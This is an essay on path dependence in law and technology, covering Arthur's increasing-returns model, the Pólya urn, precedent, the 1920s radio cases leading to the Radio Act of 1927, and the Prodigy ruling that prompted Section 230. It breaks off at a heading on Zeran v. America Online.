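# How minor early disputes settled the rules for new technologies, and what this suggests for AI

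## How a small early decision can shape later rules

New technologies usually reach the public before anyone has written rules for them. Courts, regulators and companies settle the first disputes with existing rules, and some of those settlements last for decades. In 1926 a Chicago radio station won a court case after defying a licence that limited it to two hours of broadcasting a week, and within a year Congress passed a new statute for all American radio. In 1956 a federal appeals court overturned a ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece to keep conversations private, and regulators later relied on that ruling when they opened the telephone network to other companies' equipment. Few people had a stake in either dispute when it began. Courts, agencies and companies are now making similar early decisions about artificial intelligence (AI).

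A *minor early dispute* is a disagreement over a new technology that involved little money or few people when it was decided. The term covers such disputes whether or not they had lasting effects.

*Path dependence* means that earlier decisions change which later decisions are possible, easy or likely. *Lock-in* is stronger: a rule is so hard to change that it stays even when many people would now choose another. A rule can be shaped by earlier decisions and still be easy to repeal. Much of the difficulty of changing a rule comes from *reliance*, the investments and habits that people build on it. People may come to rely on a *default*, the rule or setting that applies when nobody chooses otherwise, without ever considering an alternative.

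### Increasing returns

Economists worked out much of this theory in the 1980s to explain why markets sometimes settle on one technology and stay there. Their central idea was increasing returns, which means that the more people adopt something, the more the next person gains by adopting it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference between left and right. Something as slight as a dog running into the road can put one side far enough ahead that everyone else joins it. The winning side need not be the better one, and a small incentive to individual drivers will not make them switch.

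In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive in random order, half of them preferring A and half preferring B. A buyer who prefers B values A at a + s × (number of earlier A buyers) and B at b + s × (number of earlier B buyers), where b is larger than a and s is the benefit that each earlier buyer adds. That buyer chooses A once A's lead exceeds (b − a)/s. If B's natural advantage is worth 10 units and each earlier buyer adds 1, a lead of 11 is enough. Past this tipping point, both types buy A and its lead can only grow. Under diminishing returns, the effects of random arrival order average out instead.

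The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to the 1860s and 1870s, when the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs without typebars did not need the layout. When touch typing arrived, its teachers adapted it to Remington's QWERTY machines. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing a keyboard was getting cheaper for manufacturers, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

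David concluded that the industry had standardised too early on the wrong system. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) dispute this kind of claim in *Path Dependence*. Whether or not the system was the wrong one, the typists' training held the layout in place, and that training is reliance in the sense given above.

### The Pólya urn

A simple model from probability theory shows why timing matters. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

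Suppose the first draw is red. The urn now holds two red balls and one black, so red has a share of 2/3, and 2/3 is also the expected share in the long run. This follows from a short calculation. With r red balls among n, the expected share after the next draw is

(r/n) × (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) × r/(n + 1) = r/n,

which is the share before the draw. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, and *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) gives the general result for urns with any starting contents.

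If an urn holds 50 balls of each colour, adding one red ball raises the expected long-run share of red from 1/2 to 51/101, or about 50.5%. That is an increase of half a percentage point, compared with almost 17 in the young urn. Early intervention in a technology is easier for the same reason, but people then know least about what the technology will do. This difficulty is known as the Collingridge dilemma.

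These figures are averages, and a single run can end far from them. When a run starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, according to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) plots five simulated runs of 1,000 steps each, in which the share varies widely at first, then settles at a different level each time. A first red draw raises the chance that red ends up in the majority from 50% to 75%, while the extra red ball among a hundred others raises it to only about 54%.

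In this simple urn, neither colour drives out the other. David used a stronger version, with unbounded increasing returns, in which one colour's share is certain to approach 100%, though nobody can predict which. The simple urn therefore models lasting influence, but modelling lock-in requires the stronger version.

### What the urn leaves out

Unlike the balls in the urn, which differ only in colour, rules differ in quality, and a bad rule gives people a reason to look for a better one. People can also change a rule deliberately. When a legislature repeals a statute, it in effect empties the urn and starts again, which may harm people who relied on the old law.

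The order of the draws also has no effect on the urn's final contents. Page (2006) points out in *Path Dependence* that three draws of one colour followed by one of the other leave the urn exactly as the reverse sequence would. Both sequences have the same probability, 1/20. In legal and political history, the order of events usually matters more. Page also describes a variant in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, so the urn drifts back towards equal shares. Politics can work this way too, because a victory for one side may rouse the other.

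The past can constrain the present in ways other than increasing returns. Page cites Jacob Hacker's history of American health insurance. Wage controls during the Second World War stopped employers from raising pay but not from offering benefits, so employers competed for workers with health cover. Unions and workers came to expect it, and the health system developed to serve firms more than individuals. Each step made the alternatives harder to adopt, and the arrangement outlasted the wage controls.

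### Who decides, and whom a decision binds

Who made an early decision partly determines how easily others can undo it. In the United States, a *trial court* hears evidence, finds the facts and applies the law to the parties in the case, who are bound by its judgment. Other judges may find its reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it. In the federal system, even a judge in the same courthouse can decide differently.

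An *appeals court* reviews a trial court's decision for legal errors, normally without hearing witnesses again. Its published decisions bind the trial courts below it and usually its own later panels. Most federal appeals courts cover a region, so a ruling from the court that covers California does not bind a court in New York. The Supreme Court's decisions on federal law bind every court in the country, and each state's highest court is the final authority on that state's law.

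A *precedent* is an earlier decision that later courts must follow or tend to follow, a practice lawyers call *stare decisis*. Only a fairly small part of what a court writes sets a precedent. As *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* explains, a decision has authority only on the issues that the case raised. The part that settles those issues is the *holding*, and everything else is *dicta*. If a court decides that someone trespassed by hovering a drone over a neighbour's garden, its passing remarks about satellites are dicta.

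Judges nevertheless often follow opinions that do not bind them. *Precedent as Permission* gives two reasons. An earlier opinion is a shortcut to a reasonably good answer, and it shields a judge from political and other pressure to depart from case law. Both reasons are especially strong for a new technology. When only one court has considered a question, its opinion is the only shortcut available, even if it comes from a trial judge deciding a small claim.

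Courts can also leave a precedent behind by *distinguishing* it, which means finding a difference in the facts that justifies a different result. *The Virtue of Path Dependence in the Law* (Sourgens, 2016) gives phone searches as an example. It had once been reasonable to treat a phone in a suspect's pocket like any other container, but in *Riley v. California* (2014) the Supreme Court refused to treat smartphones that way, citing their immense storage capacity. Some early rules last only a few years. In 1927, early in the motor age, the Court held that a driver unsure whether a train was coming should stop and get out to look, but it limited that rule in 1934.

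An *agency* such as the Federal Communications Commission has only the powers that a statute gives it. It can use them to issue licences, decide individual cases and write general regulations. A court can set aside decisions that go beyond the statute, and the agency can reverse its own policy if it explains why. A *legislature* can act without waiting for a dispute. Congress can write a general rule for the future and can override the courts' reading of a statute, though it cannot overturn their reading of the Constitution by ordinary legislation. These formal powers make it the easiest place to undo an early mistake, but passing a law takes votes and time, and Pierson (2000) argues that some political courses of action become almost impossible to reverse once begun.

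### Three kinds of path dependence in law

Economic models fit law imperfectly. The most influential attempt to adapt them is legal scholar Oona Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), which distinguishes three kinds of path dependence in the common law, the body of law that judges build up through their decisions.

With *increasing returns*, each decision makes a similar one more likely. Following existing reasoning saves a judge the work of constructing new reasoning, and agencies that decide case by case behave in much the same way. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, developed much of American privacy policy through individual enforcement actions. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* describes standards so specific that they have come to resemble rules. The FTC relied mostly on its power to punish deception, such as when a company breaks its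 own privacy promises. *Privacy Enforcement and Path Dependence* suggests that this accumulated practice may have made the deception approach harder to change than the FTC's less developed power over unfair conduct.

In *evolutionary* path dependence, long periods of stability are broken by sudden change, but even the sudden change starts from what already exists. The law of workplace accidents followed this pattern. In *Priestley v Fowler* (1837), an English court rejected the claim of a butcher's servant who was injured when his master's overloaded cart broke down. Later judges in England and the United States treated the decision as a precedent, and American law came to bar claims when a fellow worker had caused the injury, or when the injured worker had accepted the risk or had also been careless. Witt's *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910* recounts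 the sudden change. In 1910 New York passed a law that compensated injured workers regardless of fault, and 39 states had followed by the end of the decade. New York's highest court struck down the state's first version in 1911, and the state had to amend its constitution to replace it.

The strand missing from the urn is *sequencing*, meaning that the order in which questions reach a court can change the answers. Hathaway's example is the campaign of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) against *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that allowed "separate but equal" facilities for Black and white Americans. The NAACP's lawyers first won cases about law schools and graduate education, where states struggled to show that separate provision was equal. Those victories helped lead to *Brown v. Board of Education*, which ended legal segregation in public schools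 in 1954. These were *test cases*, lawsuits brought or provoked to obtain a ruling on a general question. The choice of facts also matters. In the formal models in Shahshahani's *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?*, a court may distort the law to spare someone a hardship that existing doctrine overlooks, so a strategic litigant has good reason to choose the case carefully.

Bell (2013) argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that how far a legal rule can change depends largely on how many other parts of the law rest on it. This is a useful measure for new technologies because little other law usually rests on an early ruling at first, but a great deal may twenty years later.

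Lawyers disagree about how much of this is a fault. Hathaway would have courts relax *stare decisis* where following the past is likely to be especially harmful. Sourgens replies that the rigidity keeps judges accountable, and that a much more open system would tend towards arbitrary rule. Gillette (2000), in *The Path Dependence of the Law*, identifies a problem that applies directly to new technology. A judge who sees nothing new in a case has little need to justify applying the old rule, and so may not notice that conditions have changed. Gillette quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's complaint that tradition can acquire "a new and broader scope than it had when it had a meaning".

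### From a small ruling to a lasting rule

In radio, telephony, software, the internet and biotechnology, small decisions became lasting rules in five main ways. These ways can overlap, and some never involve a court.

- **A statute written in response.** A ruling exposes a gap in the law, or produces a result that legislators dislike, and they pass a statute. Radio regulation and the American law of online defamation both developed this way. Sometimes the statute reverses the ruling that prompted it. It can also amount to *codification*, which means writing an existing practice or ruling into a statute or treaty.
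- **A principle reused.** A court or agency decides a narrow question for a reason broad enough to cover other products. The rules on telephone attachments are the main example.
- **A classification.** Someone places a new thing in an existing legal category, and the category's rules come with it. Software entered copyright law by this route.
- **Private terms and conventions copied.** One organisation drafts a licence or a technical convention, and others adopt it because copying costs less than starting afresh.
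- **A temporary limit kept.** Scientists or officials set a cautious limit while they wait for better evidence, then leave it in place, as happened in biotechnology. A *sunset clause*, which ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it, forces them to look at the question again.

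## Radio: rulings that exposed a gap in the law and the statute that filled it

The gap in American radio law was in the Radio Act of 1912, which Congress wrote with radio telegraphy in mind. The Act made it a crime to transmit across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. Every licence had to state the station's wavelengths and hours, but Congress put the detailed regulations in the Act itself. These regulations reserved the wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres for the government, for example, and required some private stations near naval ones to stay silent for the first fifteen minutes of each hour.

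In October 1912 the Attorney General advised that the Secretary could not add rules of his own, because Congress had given him "no general regulative power". The House committee behind the bill had compared the new licences to the papers the government issued to more than 25,000 merchant ships. On this reading, the Secretary registered stations and could not choose among them.

That began to matter once broadcasting started. The Federal Judicial Center's history *Early Radio in the Federal Courts* dates the broadcasting boom from November 1920, when the Pittsburgh station KDKA broadcast the national election results. By the spring of 1922, a government conference on radio telephony was asking Congress to give the Secretary adequate authority, according to the *Radio Service Bulletin* (1922). The Secretary, future president Herbert Hoover, called the state of broadcasting "simply intolerable"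 in *The Urgent Need for Radio Legislation* and wrote that his department had no adequate solution.

The first important ruling concerned Intercity Radio, a telegraph company that sent messages between New York and other cities. Its licence expired in November 1921, and Hoover refused to issue another because he could find no wavelength on which the company would not interfere with other stations. The company sued, and in February 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him. Justice Van Orsdel, in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* (1923), agreed with the Attorney General's 1912 opinion and held that the Secretary had to license every qualified applicant. The Secretary could choose only the wavelength, selecting the one he thought would cause the least interference. Hoover therefore still seemed able to tell each station which wavelength to use.

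### The Zenith case

In September 1925 the Zenith Radio Corporation received a licence for its station at Mount Prospect, near Chicago. The licence allowed broadcasts on a wavelength of 332.4 metres on Thursday nights from 10 to 12, and only when General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. That December the station began broadcasting at other times and on 329.5 metres. The government prosecuted Zenith and its president, E. F. McDonald, for operating outside the licence on four dates. The maximum fine was $500, but the company could also have lost its equipment if convicted.

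McDonald was already involved in the debate over radio policy. The proceedings of the Fourth National Radio Conference, which Hoover opened in November 1925, list him on a committee under Wallace White, a Maine congressman working on radio legislation.

Neither side disputed the facts, so the case turned on what the 1912 Act had made a crime. Judge Wilkerson, in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), found for Zenith in April 1926, for three reasons:

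- **The hours.** The Act required a licence to state hours, but Congress had not given the Secretary power to make regulations. The only regulation on dividing time was the one protecting naval and military stations. The requirement was at best ambiguous, and courts do not stretch an ambiguous criminal statute to cover conduct that is not clearly within it.
- **The missing standard.** If the Secretary could divide time between Zenith and General Electric, what rule had Congress given him for doing it? Wilkerson saw none. Reading the Act to allow such a choice would raise doubts about whether it was constitutional, and courts avoid such readings where they can.
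- **The penalty.** Broadcasting on the wrong wavelength did fall under one of the Act's own regulations. Congress had set a separate penalty of $100 for breaking those regulations, and a specific penalty displaces a general one.

Wilkerson added that it was "unnecessary to decide" the other questions the lawyers had argued. He did not rule that the Secretary could never assign a wavelength, and on his reasoning the government might still have sought the $100 penalty for using 329.5 metres. Because he sat in a trial court, his judgment bound only the parties.

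### How a narrow ruling became a general one

The Commerce Department now had two decisions that were hard to reconcile. Van Orsdel had written that the Secretary could select a station's wavelength, while Wilkerson had acquitted a station that ignored the Secretary's selection. The department could not safely rely on either. Van Orsdel's appeals court in Washington did not bind courts in Illinois, and its remarks about selecting wavelengths were arguably dicta, since Intercity's complaint was that it had no licence at all. *A request for decision on radio law* (1926), a note in an electrical engineers' journal, reported that the department asked the Attorney General to rule on its full authority because the decisions were confusing and Congress had failed to act.

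William Donovan, the acting Attorney General, answered in July 1926 that the 1912 Act gave the Secretary no authority to assign channels, fix hours, limit power or grant licences for limited periods (summarised in *United States v. American Bond & Mortgage Co.*, Wilkerson 1929). His opinion applied to every station in the country, whereas Wilkerson's earlier ruling had decided only whether one company had committed a crime.

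An Attorney General's opinion does not bind the courts, and Hoover could have kept assigning wavelengths until a higher court stopped him. Instead, he announced that month that he would no longer enforce the existing system, under which the first station on a wavelength could keep it (Hazlett 1998, *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*). Much of the effect that people later attributed to the Zenith case depended on the Attorney General's opinion and Hoover's decision to stop enforcement.

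The Secretary still had to license everyone who applied, so the number of stations rose quickly. *Time*'s article *Radio*, written about a decade later, put the increase at more than 200 stations in less than a year. Stations moved to better channels and raised their power, and listeners heard whistling or two programmes at once. The magazine *Radio Broadcast*, in *The Courts Aid in the Radio Tangle*, said Zenith's station had caused the trouble "almost singlehanded". The Federal Radio Commission (1927), the new regulator Congress set up that year, instead traced the trouble in its first annual report to July 1926, when it became clear that the department could not allocate frequencies.

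### The Oak Leaves order and the waiver

With no regulator to protect them, established stations turned to the courts. The *Chicago Tribune*'s station, WGN, had broadcast on 302.8 metres since December 1925 to an audience of more than 500,000, according to Moultry's summary of *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*. A smaller Chicago station then moved close enough on the dial to interfere with it, and the *Tribune* asked a state trial court to keep the smaller station away. The *Tribune*'s main arguments all appealed to reliance. According to Case Briefs Co's summary of the case, it argued that it had used the wavelength first, that it had spent money on the station, and that listeners knew WGN by its place on the dial.

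In November 1926 the judge sided with the *Tribune* and ordered the other station to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from the newspaper's frequency. The order was temporary and came from a county court, but if courts generally protected the first user of a wavelength against later arrivals, stations could have come to own their frequencies much as settlers had come to own land.

Congress acted against that possibility within weeks. A joint resolution of 8 December 1926, recorded in the U.S. Code's title *Telegraphs, Telephones, and Radiotelegraphs*, limited new broadcasting licences to 90 days. It also required every applicant to sign a waiver of any right to a wavelength, or to "the use of the ether", based on an earlier licence or use. The 90-day limit partly wrote into law a practice that Donovan had found unauthorised, since Zenith's licence had run for three months.

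The resolution was a stopgap. The House and the Senate had each passed a radio bill but disagreed about whether the Secretary of Commerce or a new commission should regulate broadcasting. They compromised early in 1927, and the *United States Radio Act of 1927* became law on 23 February.

### What the 1927 Act fixed

The Act settled two matters for a long time, the first of which was ownership. Section 1 provided for the use of radio channels, "but not the ownership thereof", under limited-term federal licences. A broadcasting licence could last no more than three years and gave the station no right to the frequency after it expired. Congress made the waiver permanent. A station also needed the regulator's written consent to transfer its licence.

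The other was the test for granting a licence. The regulator was to approve an application if "public interest, convenience, or necessity would be served". Congress did not define the phrase, but it was the kind of standard Wilkerson had looked for in the 1912 Act and not found. The Act also explicitly gave the regulator the powers that Donovan had said the Secretary lacked: to assign frequencies, transmitting power and operating hours, and to refuse a licence.

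The regulator was the Federal Radio Commission, which had five members, each from a different region. Under a compromise between the House and Senate, most of its powers were to pass to the Secretary of Commerce after one year, leaving the commission to handle disputes and appeals. Congress postponed the transfer in March 1928 and March 1929, and in December 1929 it left the powers with the commission indefinitely.

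Because a licence gave no ownership of a frequency, a station could lose its frequency when the licence expired. This soon happened to the American Bond & Mortgage Company, which had run a station in Chicago since 1924 and moved it to the suburb of Homewood in 1927. In 1928 the commission divided the clear channels, those reserved for a single high-powered station at a time, equally among five zones of the country. The Homewood station's frequency went to the southern zone, where two Texas stations were to share it. The commission's engineers calculated that another station on the channel would cut the area of good reception from about 500,000 square miles to 17,000 or 18,000. The commission refused to renew the company's licence.

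The company threatened to broadcast anyway, and the government took it to court. The case came before Wilkerson, the judge who had acquitted Zenith. The company argued that the public-interest standard was too vague and that the 1927 Act let the government destroy an established business. Wilkerson wrote that the public could not enjoy the benefits of radio at all without national regulation. He had read the 1912 Act narrowly because Congress had not granted the power that the government claimed, but Congress did grant it in 1927.

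### From the 1934 Act to auctions

The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and kept the public-interest standard. The new agency also regulated telephones and later ruled on the Carterfone, a device that connected two-way radios to telephone lines.

Over the next decades, regulators used the standard to do much more than prevent interference. By the end of 1938, 341 of the country's 660 commercial stations were affiliated with a national network, and network stations used 97% of night-time broadcasting power. In 1941 the FCC announced that it would refuse licences to stations whose contracts gave a network too much control. It cited the 1939 World Series, for which one network had bought the broadcasting rights. That network offered the games to stations affiliated with its rivals, but exclusivity clauses forced those stations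 to decline, and many listeners missed the games.

The networks sued and lost. In *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court held that Congress had given the FCC broad power to see that stations served the public. The Court justified regulation on the ground that there were not enough frequencies for everyone who wanted one. It also held that refusing a licence on public-interest grounds did not violate freedom of speech.

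In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Court used the same reasoning to uphold rules requiring stations to give airtime for replies. It said that if 100 people want licences and there are only 10 frequencies, nobody can have a constitutional right to a licence. The opinion's account of radio's early history cited the Zenith case, 43 years after Wilkerson's ruling. In Bell's terms, much other law now rested on the 1927 settlement.

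Meanwhile, economists had begun to question its basis. In 1951 a law student named Leo Herzel proposed selling licences to the highest bidder, and the economist Ronald Coase developed the idea in 1959. He argued that almost every resource is scarce and that a market usually decides who gets it. He compared interference to a conflict between two people who want to use the same field, one to grow wheat and the other to park cars. The law solves that problem by giving someone an exclusive right to the field, and Coase thought it could do the same with frequencies.

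Congress took another 34 years to agree even in part. Hazlett lists more than twenty failed proposals to charge for frequencies, beginning with one from an American Bar Association committee in 1927. A bill for licence fees passed the House in 1932. In the 1970s the FCC imposed fees on its own initiative, but the courts ruled that it had no statutory authority to do so and made it refund the money.

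Until the 1980s the FCC chose among rival applicants through comparative hearings, in which each tried to show that it would serve the public best. Mobile telephones made this impractical, because the FCC had more than 1,400 local licences to award. In 1981 Congress let it hold lotteries instead. Nearly 400,000 applications arrived, many from firms that existed only to enter the lotteries, and Hazlett estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion.

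Congress finally authorised auctions in 1993. The first took place in July 1994, when bidders paid $617 million for ten paging-type licences in five days. Total sales had passed $20 billion by April 1996, though some winning bidders later defaulted. To explain the timing, Hazlett points to the growing economic importance of wireless services other than broadcasting. The Clinton administration also wanted the revenue.

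The auctions changed how the government chose licensees but left most of the 1927 settlement in place. Congress at first allowed them only for services that charged subscribers, which excluded ordinary radio and television, and it exempted renewals of existing licences. Winning bidders bought permission to use a frequency under a federal licence, on the FCC's conditions.

Broadcasting was exempt partly because stations had come to rely on their licences. The 1927 Act denied them property rights in their frequencies, but regulators usually renewed licences and approved sales, so licences became valuable, tradable assets. The economist Harvey Levin found that about 80% of the profits of stations on VHF, the main television band, came from the scarcity value of their licences. Broadcasters therefore had good reason to defend the system. They argued that they had a long-standing understanding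 with the government that they could use the airwaves without charge in return for serving the public.

### What caused the 1927 Act?

Coase thought the system had begun as a mistake and that lawmakers had never seriously considered using prices. Hazlett's research undermined that account by showing that lawmakers knew about private rights in frequencies and rejected them. Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the Act, later recalled that Congress had meant from the start "to prevent private ownership of wave lengths".

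Hazlett describes the result as a bargain in which established broadcasters accepted public-interest duties in return for protection from new competitors, and politicians gained influence over a powerful medium. Dill noted that commercial broadcasters were the first to suggest the public-interest standard. On this view, the *Oak Leaves* order threatened the bargain because a judge had shown that ordinary property law could control interference without a regulator. Hazlett also suspects that Hoover let the airwaves fall into confusion to pressure Congress.

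Twight (1998), in *What congressmen knew and when they knew it*, replied that this account of *Oak Leaves* gets the chronology wrong, because Congress had begun moving towards a radio act months before the Chicago judge ruled. She agrees that politicians exploited the confusion, and she traces Donovan's opinion to personal ties between officials in the executive branch. In *Oak Leaves and the Origins of the 1927 Radio Act*, a response published alongside her article, Hazlett (1998) maintained that the order "helped motivate Congress" and that Twight's evidence supported his main argument. The historian Hugh Aitken had already taken a middle position. He thought this "a heavy burden to place on a single decision in a single state court", but added that people discussed the order widely and that it could have determined the industry's future if other courts had followed it.

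Neither *Zenith* nor *Oak Leaves* can have given Congress the idea of forbidding ownership of wavelengths. In January 1926, three months before the *Zenith* ruling and ten before *Oak Leaves*, Senator Robert Howell of Nebraska was already promoting a bill to make stations give up any claim to own a wavelength. He wanted to act before anyone came to rely on such a claim. When Dill asked him at a hearing whether anyone had made one, Howell replied that people were contemplating it, and that he wanted the claims in the open "now, and not 25 years from now".

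*Oak Leaves* may still have played a smaller role. The order came a few weeks before the December resolution. The *Congressional Record* reprinted it on 10 December, two days after the resolution took effect, and a member called it a "famous case" in the House debate. Legislators therefore knew about it while they were completing the Act, but the dates cannot show whether it changed a vote or a clause. Finding out would require comparing drafts from before and after November, or finding members who said it had changed their minds.

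The same test applies to *Zenith*. Hoover and the radio conferences had been asking for a new law since 1922, and Congress passed one seven months after Donovan's opinion. This suggests that the ruling and the opinion affected the Act's timing more than its content, although bills were already moving through Congress before either and might have passed anyway.

Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, argue that fear of concentrated political power shaped the content of the Act. In 1924 Hoover told Congress that no person or group should ever have the right to decide what Americans could hear. In 1926 Luther Johnson, a congressman from Texas, said that if one company bought every newspaper, someone could start another, but nobody could start another radio station once the frequencies had run out. Moss and Fein add that the Act barred foreigners from holding licences, which made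 little sense if the spectrum was an economic resource like any other.

They concede that their explanation does not cover everything. Congress regulated all users of radio, including those with no influence over public opinion, and the government did not open more frequencies to broadcasters, although doing so would have reduced the danger of monopoly. Both facts fit Hazlett's bargain better. Speeches also cannot prove sincerity, because a legislator who wanted influence over broadcasters would have had good reason to talk about monopoly. The two explanations are compatible, and the surviving evidence does not show which motive accounted for more votes.

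A separate dispute concerns whether private rights would have worked. Jackson (2023), in *Dispelling Revisionist Myths Regarding Spectrum Property Rights in the 1920s*, argues that advocates of such rights overlook how radio behaved at the time. The frequencies then in use carried signals much further than most of those in use today, and equipment was crude. Jackson concludes that a market would have given cities more stations but deprived rural listeners of much of their service.

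One difficulty was the lack of room on the broadcasting band, which by the late 1920s ran from 550 to 1,500 kilocycles. If every Chicago station had won the 50-kilocycle separation that the *Tribune* obtained, only about 20 could have broadcast at a time, and the Chicago area had more than 40. Courts could have ordered narrower gaps, and stations could have shared hours or bought one another out, but judges would have had to make many of the technical choices that Congress gave to the commission.

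According to Moss and Fein, no other nation chose a market in frequencies, and most controlled radio more tightly than the United States did. So if Zenith had not defied its Thursday-night licence, Congress might have acted later, but it would probably still have refused to let stations own the airwaves.

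## Online defamation: a trial-court ruling that Congress overrode

The Radio Act of 1927 became law ten months after a trial judge ruled for Zenith. Section 230, the main American statute on liability for what people post online, also became law within a year of a trial ruling. The link between ruling and statute is easier to show for Section 230, because members of Congress named the ruling and explained why they wanted to undo it.

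The ruling concerned defamation, harming someone's reputation with a false statement. American law had long distinguished between publishers and distributors of other people's words. A newspaper that prints a defamatory letter is a *publisher*, as liable as if it had written the letter itself. A bookshop, library or newsstand is a *distributor*, liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory, because booksellers cannot read everything they stock the way editors choose what a newspaper prints. In *Smith v. California* (1959), a case about an obscene book, the Supreme Court reasoned that if booksellers were liable for books they had not read, they would sell only those they had inspected, and the public would have less to read.

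The online services of the early 1990s did not fit neatly into either category. CompuServe, Prodigy and America Online (AOL) charged subscribers for access to news, databases and bulletin boards, but people outside the companies wrote much of the text.

### CompuServe and Prodigy

The first case began as a dispute between two newsletters. CompuServe carried *Rumorville*, a daily report on broadcast journalism, in a forum that an outside company managed. In 1990 Robert Blanchard and his company, Cubby, developed a rival called *Skuttlebut*. They sued CompuServe because *Rumorville* had suggested that people at *Skuttlebut* got *Rumorville*'s stories "through some back door", called *Skuttlebut* a "start-up scam" and said that Blanchard's last employer had "bounced" him.

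*Rumorville*'s publisher loaded each issue onto CompuServe's computers, and CompuServe had no chance to read it first. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal trial judge in New York called the service "an electronic, for-profit library" and treated it as a distributor (the course readings *Too Much Speech or Not Enough?* reprint an edited version of the ruling). Blanchard had no evidence that CompuServe knew or should have known about the statements, so he lost without a trial. An article from the digital-rights group EFF noted that the decision did not bind courts elsewhere but might become a model for them.

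The second case began in October 1994, when an unidentified user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board wrote that a share offering involving the brokerage Stratton Oakmont was "100% criminal fraud" and that the firm was a "cult of brokers" who lied for a living or got fired. Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy for $200 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission had already investigated the firm for irregularities, according to *Judge clears way for libel suit in cyberspace* (1995), a report by the press-freedom group RCFP.

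Prodigy marketed itself as a family service and had publicly compared itself to a responsible newspaper. It used software to screen posts for offensive language and published content guidelines. It also contracted with "Board Leaders", who enforced the guidelines and could delete messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Ain (1995) held that this amounted to editorial control, which made Prodigy a publisher. He fully agreed with the *Cubby* decision and said bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookshops or libraries, but he found that Prodigy's own policies and staffing set it apart.

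Prodigy's users posted 60,000 messages a day. At one minute each, reading them all would have taken 1,000 hours a day. Prodigy could not check every message, and checking some risked making it liable for the rest. A service that removed offensive posts was therefore in a worse legal position than one that left everything up. Ain anticipated this objection and replied that customers who wanted a family service would pay enough to cover the added risk.

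### How much the Prodigy ruling counted for

Ain sat in one county's branch of the New York Supreme Court, which is the state's trial-level court, so no other judge had to follow his ruling. He also had not found Prodigy liable. Kovaka (1995) wrote in a media-law newsletter that a trial still had to determine whether the posts were false and whether Prodigy had taken enough care.

That trial never took place. In late October 1995, Stratton Oakmont agreed to drop the suit and not to oppose Prodigy's request that Ain reverse his ruling. In return, Prodigy said it was sorry if the posts had caused any injury, though its lawyers insisted this was not an apology (RCFP, *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements*, 1995). The Digital Media Law Project's *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (2007) lists the case as settled that month, but Ain wrote in December that Prodigy still would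 not settle unless he withdrew the ruling.

Ain refused. In an order also titled *Stratton Oakmont, Inc. v. Prodigy Svcs. Co* (1995), he wrote that the law had fallen behind the technology and that there was "a real need for some precedent". Prodigy had also submitted new statements from two people who had worked for it. One said he had been speculating when he described the Board Leaders' role, and the other said the judge had been given a false impression of how much Prodigy controlled its boards. Ain rejected this evidence because Prodigy could have submitted it the first time and gave no reason for not doing so. The most influential ruling on online speech of its day may therefore have depended partly on Prodigy's failure to submit evidence earlier.

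### The drafting of Section 230

By then the House had voted to override him. Congress was rewriting telecommunications law, and in February 1995 Senator James Exon of Nebraska had introduced a bill to punish people who sent indecent material to minors online. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden introduced an alternative, the Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act, on 30 June, five weeks after Ain's ruling. They wanted to encourage private companies to give users more control over what they saw.

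When the House debated the proposal on 4 August, nobody claimed the ten minutes set aside for opponents, so Wyden used them to support it. Cox compared the two New York cases and called the result "backward", according to the Congressional Record's *Text of Debate and Roll Call Vote from HR 1978* (1995). The House approved the amendment by 420 votes to 4, according to a timeline from EFF. A committee of both chambers then put Exon's penalties and the Cox-Wyden text into the same law, which President Clinton signed on 8 February 1996. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in 1997 but left Section 230 in force.

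The committee said in its report that one of the section's specific purposes was to overrule the Prodigy decision. The protection against being treated as a publisher responded directly to Ain's ruling in that case, although Exon's bill shows that Congress might well have passed some law on online indecency without the ruling. Ain himself had noted that Congress might soon displace it.

Under Section 230(c)(1), courts may not treat a provider or user of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects a provider that removes material in good faith because it considers the material obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Neither provision blocks federal criminal prosecutions or intellectual property claims, and neither covers a provider's own words, because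 the statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

Rozenshtein (2023) points out in *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* that Congress could have reversed Ain with a much narrower sentence, one that only forbade courts from treating a service as a publisher because it moderated. Subsection (c)(1) applies whether or not a service moderates, so it plainly goes further. How much further depends on the meaning of "publisher". Ain had used the word for newspapers as opposed to bookshops, but lawyers also used it for anyone who passed a statement on. Section 230 never mentions distributors, and the committee's report covers the whole section in only half a page.

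### *Zeran v. America Online*

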